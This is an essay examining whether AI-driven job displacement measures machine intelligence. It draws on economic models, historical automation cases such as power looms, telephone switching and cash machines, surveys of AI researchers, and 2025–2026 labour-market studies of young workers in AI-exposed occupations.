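AI researchers have long described human-level machines in terms of work. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Jobs are an attractive standard because they are varied. The US government's database of occupations describes more than 900, from roofers to anaesthetists, and a system that could replace people in most of them could hardly rely on one narrow ability.

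Jobs are also hard to game. A developer can train a model on exam questions without making it useful for much else, but a model trained to do all of an accountant's work would be useful as an accountant. Employers lose money if they misjudge a model. One who replaces a bookkeeper with software that invents invoices has to deal with the tax authorities, whereas a benchmark's makers lose nothing if a model passes by luck. Daily use also creates thousands of opportunities for the rare, absurd mistakes that Davis feared a controlled test would miss.

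In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". MIRI quotes his first version, in which AI programs would have to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson then dropped the requirement that machines take over the jobs, and asked only whether "we have the capability to automate them". One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Whip makers lost their work because people stopped driving buggies, so a count of lost jobs could have wrongly suggested that a machine had the skill to replace them.

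MIRI suggests running the test with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. Probably nobody could pass them all, but an AGI should be able to train itself for each one. This version is practical, but it loses much of the advantage of using jobs as the measure, because it is another set of exams. A machine could pass them without being able to do the jobs, as GPT-4 passed the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

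OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by ability, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, whether or not anyone uses them. Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition and treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate stages. AI could therefore meet the best-known economic definitions of AGI by being able to do people's jobs, even if it had not displaced any workers.

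In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing AI by how much money it can make. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, the AI would get $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and putting the product on sale. Suleyman expected AI to pass within two years.

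The test requires planning and action over a long period, which an exam does not. But profit also depends on luck. If an AI had only a 2 per cent chance of success, a company that ran it 100 times would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one pass, so a reported pass means little unless the company reports its failures too. Profit also depends on competition. If every online seller had an equally good AI, profits would shrink, and a system that passed one year could fail the next without getting any worse. A pass would not necessarily displace anyone either, since the product might be one that no company had sold before.

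### From ability to displacement

An AI that can do a task displaces workers only if it does the task reliably and for less than a worker's wage. The employer must also trust the results, be allowed to use the AI, and then adopt it and reorganise the work around it. Even then, the employer may need just as many people if customers buy much more of the cheaper product.

An AI may be too unreliable to replace a worker even if it succeeds at most of the job's tasks. Suppose a job consists of ten text tasks a week and the AI succeeds on 70 per cent of them, roughly the rate Mertens and colleagues found for the best models of summer 2025. If its failures are independent, it would complete all ten tasks in only about 3 per cent of weeks. On average, three tasks a week would need redoing, and the employer would still need someone who could identify them.

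Labour displacement also depends on cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system this capable would qualify as AGI even if it cost $200 to do an hour's work that a person does for $40, but employers would have no financial reason to replace anyone with it. If its price later fell to $20, it could displace millions of people without becoming more capable.

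Governments can withhold permission, as Elizabeth I did in 1589 when she refused to grant a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars. Employers may also hold back from using AI because they cannot tell whether it has done the job properly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of doing a task by machine is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result, which takes human time. The paper points out that people first used AI for conversation, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

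The argument comes from an economic model rather than hiring data, but it also suggests how AI could displace workers without matching their ability. If checking an AI system is expensive and competitors are cutting costs, a company may replace its staff with a system that nobody has properly checked, even if it does the work badly.

Adoption takes time even when a technology works. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in 1892, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, did not begin replacing its operators on a large scale until around 1920. Research cited by Chicago Booth Review shows that people took up generative AI more quickly than the personal computer or the internet, but using AI for some tasks is a much smaller step than relying on it to do a colleague's work.

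Even before modern language models, researchers thought there was a large gap between what AI could do and what it was used for. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already feasibly do 21.5 per cent of the tasks people are paid for. US unemployment that year was about 4 per cent, close to its lowest level in half a century. The respondents may have overestimated what was feasible, but if they were right, the unemployment rate showed little sign of it.

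Employers also have to reorganise work before they can turn saved time into lower salary costs. In *The AI expectations gap*, an Anthropic survey (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 26 per cent of US adults who use AI at work said it cut the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less. If such a task used to take ten hours a week, the worker now has at least 7.5 hours to spare, or about a fifth of a working week. A company with one such worker cannot cut the job, and will probably give the worker something else to do. A company with six saves at least 45 hours a week and could manage with five, but only if it redistributes their work.

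The table shows how these steps could combine in two imaginary economies. Each percentage applies to the hours left after the row above.

| | Strong AI, slow employers | Weaker AI, fast employers |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours AI has the ability to cover | 80% | 30% |
| Done reliably enough | 75% | 90% |
| Cheaper than the wage | 90% | 90% |
| Permitted and trusted | 80% | 100% |
| Adopted, with work reorganised | 50% | 90% |
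| **Working hours saved** | **22%** | **22%** |

The first AI can do far more than the second, but both save the same share of working hours, so the final row alone does not show which is more capable.

### When cheaper work creates more work

Whether saved hours lead to fewer jobs depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, then

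sales = k × price^(−ε),

where *k* is a constant for the size of the market.

Suppose AI halves both the labour in each translated page and the price customers pay for it. Halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, and each page takes half as much labour, so

new employment ÷ old employment = 2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1).

The table shows what happens to an industry that starts with 100 translators.

| Elasticity | Pages sold | Translators needed | Change |
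|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 71 | down 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 141 | up 41% |

The AI has the same ability in all three rows, but someone who measured its intelligence by job losses would rate it fairly clever in the first, useless in the second, and below zero in the third.

The result also depends on how much of the saving reaches the customer. Suppose wages make up half of the price and the other costs stay the same. Halving the labour would then cut the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales would rise by 54 per cent and employment would fall by 23 per cent, instead of rising by 41 per cent. If the companies kept the whole saving as profit, half the translators would lose their jobs whatever the elasticity.

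### Displacement without intelligence

Power looms displaced large numbers of workers by repeating a fixed set of movements. They could not reason or learn, and they needed an attendant to mend broken threads. Historians estimate that Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1830 and about 43,000 in 1850. Over roughly the same period, the number of power looms in its cotton industry rose from about 55,000 to 250,000.

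Mechanised weaving at first created jobs in the United States. The economist James Bessen found that the labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98 per cent during the 19th century. Cloth became so much cheaper that Americans bought far more of it, and the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. In the 20th century, people already had plenty of cloth, so further productivity gains eliminated jobs. The effect on employment reversed because demand changed, not because the machines had reached some threshold of ability.

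Telephone switching is an even clearer case. In the early 20th century, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that when a city adopted mechanical switching, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

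A mechanical telephone switch counted electrical pulses from the dial and moved to the matching line. It could not understand a spoken request, so callers had to look up the number and dial it themselves. Callers now did part of the operator's job, so the machine did not need the abilities that part required. Self-service checkouts and online booking forms save labour in the same way.

Defenders of the proxy could reply that each of these machines affected only one kind of work, whereas the proxy concerns displacement across many unrelated occupations. This is a better test, but electric motors also replaced muscle power in many industries. The evidence would be much stronger if employers in unrelated fields replaced people with the same AI system without lowering the quality of the work, redesigning it to suit the system, or passing tasks to customers. Job losses alone do not show whether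 those conditions hold.

### Ability without displacement

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, including tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports.

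Demand for radiologists has nevertheless grown. The college calls the shortage a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. In 2025 the writer Deena Mousa reported that US training programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average income was 48 per cent higher than in 2015.

This case is weaker evidence against the proxy than it first appears. Radiologists also compare scans with the patient's history, decide how urgent a case is, explain the results and sign the report. A defender of the proxy could say that the labour market correctly showed AI could not do the whole job. But an ageing population also increased demand for scans, and the need for a doctor's signature is partly a matter of law and liability. The number of radiologists does not show how much it was affected by AI's limits, by demand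 for scans, or by law and liability.

Bank tellers held on to their jobs for decades after a machine learned to do one of their main tasks. Bessen found that the average urban bank branch in the US employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, after cash machines had spread. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. The two changes almost cancelled out:

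(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93.

The number of tellers in the US rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, according to the economist David Autor. The workforce grew faster than that, so cash machines may have kept the number of tellers lower than it would otherwise have been. By 2023 the total had fallen to around 350,000 as customers moved to banking online and banks closed branches, although cash machines had not become much more capable.

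### Why people might still work alongside AGI

Radiologists and tellers kept tasks that the machines could not do. Even if AI were better at everything, people could still keep their jobs because of comparative advantage.

Suppose an AI can draft 20 contracts or 4 lesson plans in an hour, while a teacher can draft 1 contract or 2 lesson plans. The AI gives up five contracts for each lesson plan it writes, while the teacher gives up only half a contract. If computing time is scarce, the teacher should write the lesson plans. Two of them save the AI half an hour, which is enough time to draft another ten contracts.

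The same calculation limits the teacher's wage. If AI time costs $100 an hour, nobody has a reason to pay the teacher more than $50 for the lesson plans she writes in an hour. If new software made the AI ten times as fast at both tasks, the limit would fall to $5. A teacher who accepted that wage would still count as employed, so the job figures would show no displacement.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models mathematically where this could lead. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without bound. Even when a job can be automated, automating it may not be worthwhile, because the computing power may be more useful elsewhere.

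The model divides work into bottleneck and accessory work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods or doing science, would eventually hold the economy back if it did not grow too. The economy can keep growing without more accessory work, which might include live performance, crafts and fine dining. Restrepo suggests that academic economics could also be accessory.

Computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Comparative advantage does not leave any of it to people alone, because if only people produced energy, for example, its supply could not keep up with everything else. Some accessory work may remain entirely human, because there are already enough people to do it and using computers would be a waste.

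In the long run, total output in the model is

output = A × (Q + L),

where *Q* is the available computing power, *L* is the value of all human labour measured in computing power, and *A* is the output from each unit. Suppose *L* is 100. When *Q* is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When *Q* reaches 9,900, they receive 1 per cent. Their wages have not changed and they may all still have jobs, but the economy is 50 times larger and almost all of its income goes to the owners of computers.

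The model assumes competitive markets in which wages adjust until there is work for everyone, so a machine that could do all human work might displace nobody. That is a serious problem for the proxy, even though the model does not predict that people will keep their jobs, since real people might refuse jobs that paid too little to live on.

### Abilities without a labour market

Job figures also miss abilities that few people earn a living from. Computers have played chess better than any human for more than two decades, but audiences and sponsors still pay to see people play. An AI that became excellent at planning family meals or comforting a lonely friend would displace few workers, because people mostly do those things without pay.

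Research mathematics has a tiny labour market. Fewer than 3,000 people in the US have the job title of mathematician, and if AI replaced all of them, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.002 percentage points. Replacing the country's two million or so drivers of heavy lorries would raise it by more than one point. Counting lost jobs gives lorry driving several hundred times as much weight as research mathematics. This weighting may be sensible for planning unemployment benefits, but there is no reason to think it reflects how much intelligence each job requires.

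### What researchers expect

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question was about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was about when they could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

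| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the forecast dates for these two milestones were also more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. They may also have assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, despite the instructions. This mistake is easy to make,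 since Sarma and colleagues also describe the forecast for occupations as requiring economic deployment. If many respondents made it, part of the gap reflects how long they expected employers to take to adopt the machines.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines the individual survey answers. Asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do the work, researchers gave a median of 20 for all tasks and 70 for all occupations. Asked for the chance of this within 20 years, they gave medians of 30 per cent and 2 per cent. Opinions about occupations were also polarised, with one large group putting the chance near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another thinking it almost certain.

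Adamczewski combined the two questions into a single forecast, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. This stops people from choosing whichever date suits their argument, and Adamczewski found that they had quoted the earlier date far more often. But if the two groups had different events in mind, the combined date does not describe either event.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, which it can already do. They most often named computing and mathematics occupations as likely to be among the last that machines could take over.

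Later surveys separate ability from its effects more carefully. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI under its own definition, which includes the limit on cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039.

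Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to imagine AI progressing so rapidly that by 2030 it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. In that scenario, the experts still expected 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 per cent. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

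By this forecast, AI would have displaced only about 6 per cent of the workforce 20 years after it overtook people at most tasks:

3.5 ÷ 62 ≈ 0.06.

The experts may be wrong, since nobody has seen such an economy, but their disagreements are still informative. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If the effect on jobs followed closely from AI's ability, experts who expected equally capable AI would also expect similar effects.

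Sacher and colleagues found a larger disagreement about ability between Anthropic's staff and the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Many people, whether or not they work in AI, therefore seem to find a link between ability and unemployment natural, but a survey of expectations cannot show that the link is real.

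### Measuring social consequences instead

Defenders of the proxy can also drop the claim about intelligence and argue that displacement measures AI's effect on society, which is what most people care about. On this view, if AI has put half of all paralegals out of work, it hardly matters whether it understands the law.

This is a reasonable argument for collecting data on displacement, but not for using the data to measure intelligence. An economist could report that AI had displaced a million people without claiming that it was as intelligent as they were, just as nobody infers a power loom's intelligence from the number of handloom weavers it replaced.

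Displacement is also an incomplete measure of social consequences. It leaves out people who keep their jobs at lower pay, like the freelance translators who cut their rates to keep clients. It would also miss the change in Restrepo's model, where everyone might still be working while labour's share of income fell towards zero. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the richest tenth of US households to hold 80 per cent of all wealth by 2050. A new medicine or a cyberattack on a hospital could affect thousands of lives without changing the number of people in work.

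Total employment can hide the harm that displacement does. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who came of age after automatic telephone switches arrived were just as likely to have jobs as those before them, because office and service work had grown. But they also found that ten years later, the women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

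Some decisions about AI also have to be made before its effects appear. Sarma and colleagues recommend that policies for workers respond to what happens in the labour market, including displacement, but that safety and security measures be based on what AI systems can do. A government can reasonably wait for evidence of job losses before it expands a retraining scheme. If it waited for the same evidence before preparing for AI that can break into computer networks, attacks could happen before it was ready.

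## Reading the labour-market data

Labour-market data can still show whether AI has begun to displace people on a large scale. Total employment in the United States shows little sign of this, but employers are hiring far fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of the decline in hiring is due to AI, partly because employers don't have to record why they did not hire someone.

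### What it takes to attribute a job loss to AI

To attribute a fall in employment to AI, an economist needs a measure of exposure, a starting date, a comparison group and a way to rule out other causes.

Some exposure measures estimate what AI could do. In 2024 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published ratings, made with GPT-4, of how far language models could help with each task in the US government's database of occupations. Others use records of what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index estimates what share of people's questions to Claude concern each occupation's tasks, and whether people hand over a task or get help with it.

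Most studies measure AI's effect on employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the US central bank had begun raising interest rates that March, so either AI or higher rates could have caused a fall in hiring soon afterwards. Few employers relied on AI in 2022. Fairlie and Wu suggest in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for any effect on new graduates to be detectable.

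The comparison group is used to estimate what would have happened without AI. If the number of bookkeepers falls by 6 per cent while the number of plumbers falls by 4 per cent, researchers using difference-in-differences would attribute only the extra two percentage points to AI. This assumes that the two occupations would otherwise have changed at the same rate and that AI has not affected the number of plumbers. Suppose there are 100 of each, and AI leads five people who would have become bookkeepers to train as plumbers instead. The totals become 95 and 105, a difference of ten, although AI has reduced the number of bookkeepers by only five.

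Other causes are hard to rule out because many of them affect the same workers as AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A US tax change in 2022 stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs. Offshoring is especially difficult to separate from AI because work done entirely on a screen is easy to send abroad and highly exposed to AI.

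### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They used Eloundou's ratings to divide occupations into five groups by exposure.

They found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would have been 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is

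1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%.

The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

Fewer young people are getting jobs exposed to AI. If layoffs explained the gap, young workers should have become more likely to leave exposed jobs relative to other jobs. Instead, their departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

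These workers are a small part of the labour force, which explains why the totals look normal. The two most exposed groups made up 57 per cent of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, who are less than a tenth of the sample. The missing jobs therefore amount to less than

0.57 × (1.10 − 0.89) × 0.10 ≈ 1.2%

of all jobs in the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. They tested several other explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, at firms the researchers could follow back to 2018.

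| Factors taken into account | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier changes that mainly affected goods-producing industries. Leaving out technology firms makes little difference either. The gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring and remote work are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

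Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three factors included the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the remaining gap could be zero. The right figure depends on why education matters. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge taught in college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure includes an effect that AI did not cause. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so there are few occupations with similar education levels to compare.

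During the pandemic, employment in the exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, but that gain was gone by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Relative employment then fell by roughly another 17 points. A return to normal after the pandemic boom could explain the first decline, but it is a poor explanation for the second, which took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

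The effect may also be smaller outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the 2.2-point estimate includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better than others in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. The evidence for a decline in entry-level office work is therefore fairly strong, but applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country would probably exaggerate the decline.

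### What happens to new graduates

Two papers from September 2026 on new graduates seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, compares college subjects by how exposed they are to AI. It finds that initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

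Fairlie and Wu used the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

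Both findings could be correct. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a café is employed, so unemployment does not rise, but the graduate's earnings fall and an accounting firm employs one fewer junior. The unemployment survey also covers few young people in each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found its figures for such small groups very noisy, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

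The lower earnings also help explain why the payroll study found little change in base pay. Its pay comparisons cover people who got exposed jobs and leave out those who had to settle for other work.

### Adoption without job losses in Denmark

Exposure measures do not show whether a particular employer uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) addresses this by linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, to government records of their earnings and hours. This let the researchers compare how pay and hours changed with and without adoption of AI chatbots.

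Most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Many workers also had new tasks related to AI. Yet the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for individual workers or whole workplaces. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models small labor market effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch, even for intensive users and people in early-career jobs.

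This is strong evidence that employers can adopt a useful technology widely without soon needing fewer people. But the records end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out software tasks that take people many hours. The method could also miss changes that affect everyone. If AI reduced the price of advertising copy across Denmark, agencies would lose income whether or not they used chatbots, and a comparison between the two groups might show no difference.

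The Danish results conflict with the payroll study's findings on young workers, at least for the period up to 2024. The countries have different labour markets, and the payroll study compares occupations rather than AI users and non-users. The gap it finds between occupations may also partly reflect causes other than AI that the Danish comparison removes.

### Changes in the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for displacement across the whole US workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. A standard way to measure such a change is the dissimilarity index:

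index = ½ × sum over all occupations of |share now − share before|.

If office workers fall from 60 to 57 per cent of a workforce and all other workers rise from 40 to 43 per cent, the index is 3 per cent. That is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the Yale researchers report that the labour market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to around August 2025. This is good evidence against mass displacement by that date, but much weaker evidence against the pattern in the payroll data. If a software company keeps its senior programmers and hires fewer juniors, the workforce gets older but the mix of occupations hardly changes. Even if every missing job in the ADP sample had moved to another occupation, the index would have risen by only about one point.

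Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, also found no simple link between exposure and job loss. They measured exposure by how people used Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and found that employment and wages in the most exposed US occupations grew between 2019 and 2024. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and it includes the pandemic, so the result provides little evidence about AI's effect. It does show that exposure is a poor predictor of which occupations will shrink.

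### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* estimates that the US is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published it in November 2026 with the non-profit RAISE US. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in US white-collar employment to the present. That trend would give 33.4 million jobs today, but the actual number is about 31.9 million.

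White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from about 32.6 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 or so of the 1.5 million shortfall are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never created.

The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US was set up to help workers adapt to AI and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The group has a reason to draw attention to the problem, but anyone can check the estimate by recalculating it with a different trend.

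Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, has published a figure twice as large. *Three Million Missing Jobs* used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9 per cent a year. By early 2026, employment in these industries was about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below that trend. Levanon seems to count more jobs than the November report, so the choice of trend does not explain the whole difference.

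If 3 million jobs are 8 per cent of the path, the path is 37.5 million and actual employment is about 34.5 million. With growth of 1.9 per cent a year, the path started from about 33.4 million at the end of 2019. To show the effect of the growth rate, the table changes only that rate and keeps the starting point and actual employment fixed.

| Assumed growth after 2019 | Expected jobs in early 2026 | Missing jobs |
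|---|---|---|
| 1.9% a year | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% a year | 36.6 million | 2.1 million |
| 1.0% a year | 35.5 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.5% a year | 34.4 million | none |

There is good reason to expect slower employment growth than in the late 2010s, when falling unemployment was drawing more people into work. In *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, Hobijn and Şahin (2023) examined an earlier claim that the US economy was more than five million jobs short of its pre-pandemic trend. They argued that the trend unrealistically assumed those favourable conditions would continue, and estimated the shortfall at 810,000 in October 2022. That was the month before ChatGPT came out, so comparing employment with a trend line can show millions of missing jobs that AI did not cause.

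Levanon's best reply is that white-collar employment had almost returned to its old trend by late 2022, and the gap has widened since. The information industry, which is closest to what people mean by "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, so a correction in technology hiring cannot explain most of it. Output in these industries has kept growing, as one would expect if each worker were producing more.

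But the gap began to open when AI was much less capable. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that these industries had been cutting jobs for three years, starting long before recent AI advances threatened wider losses. Professional and business services, which account for two-thirds of Levanon's gap, also include temporary-staffing agencies, security guards and cleaners. Employers often cut temporary staff first when business slows. AI may well have contributed to the shortfall, especially recently, but 1.5 million is an estimate of how far employment is below one possible path, not a count of people AI has displaced.

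### Why layoff counts miss them

A company can shrink substantially without laying anyone off. Suppose it has 100 employees, 15 leave each year and it replaces only ten of them. After three years it has 85. If it would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, it would now have 106, so the shortfall is 21 jobs.

Unemployment claims data miss most graduates who have never been hired, too, because eligibility usually depends on past earnings. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims to follow AI-related job losses in the state. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its suggestive evidence that layoffs have been more common among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

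Job advertisements can show some changes that layoff counts miss. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, according to the November report, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. However, employers sometimes advertise jobs they do not intend to fill, and AI makes advertisements easier to write.

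Layoff counts can also overstate what AI can do. Broady and colleagues cite the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 300,749 announced US job cuts in the first four months of 2026. The firm suggested that even where AI was not replacing technology workers, the money for their jobs was going to AI. In March, for example, Oracle began layoffs that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 people while increasing its spending on AI data centres. A worker can therefore lose a job because of AI even if AI cannot do the work.

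### How widely employers use AI

AI cannot displace many people at companies that do not use it. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 per cent used it daily. The two surveys can differ partly because a business survey may count a corner shop and a bank as one business each. If nine firms with ten employees each do not use AI and one firm with 210 does, only 10 per cent of firms use it, but that firm employs 70 per cent of the workers. Employees may also use a chatbot even if their company has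 not adopted one.

The share using AI daily is probably a better guide to possible displacement than the share using it a few times a year, but even daily use may save an employer little. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. A company that had replaced many of its staff with much cheaper software would normally notice the difference in its profits.

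### Capability and employment side by side

The table compares the payroll gap with three measures of AI capability over roughly the past year.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task completed half the time | 3.6 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Best score on GDPval's office tasks | 47.6% (2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
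| Best automation rate on freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Employment shortfall among exposed young workers | 15% (July 2025) | 19% (June 2026) |

The contrast is greater over a longer period. The time horizon of the best models has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, from 3.5 minutes to about a working week. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown about two percentage points less than average since November 2022.

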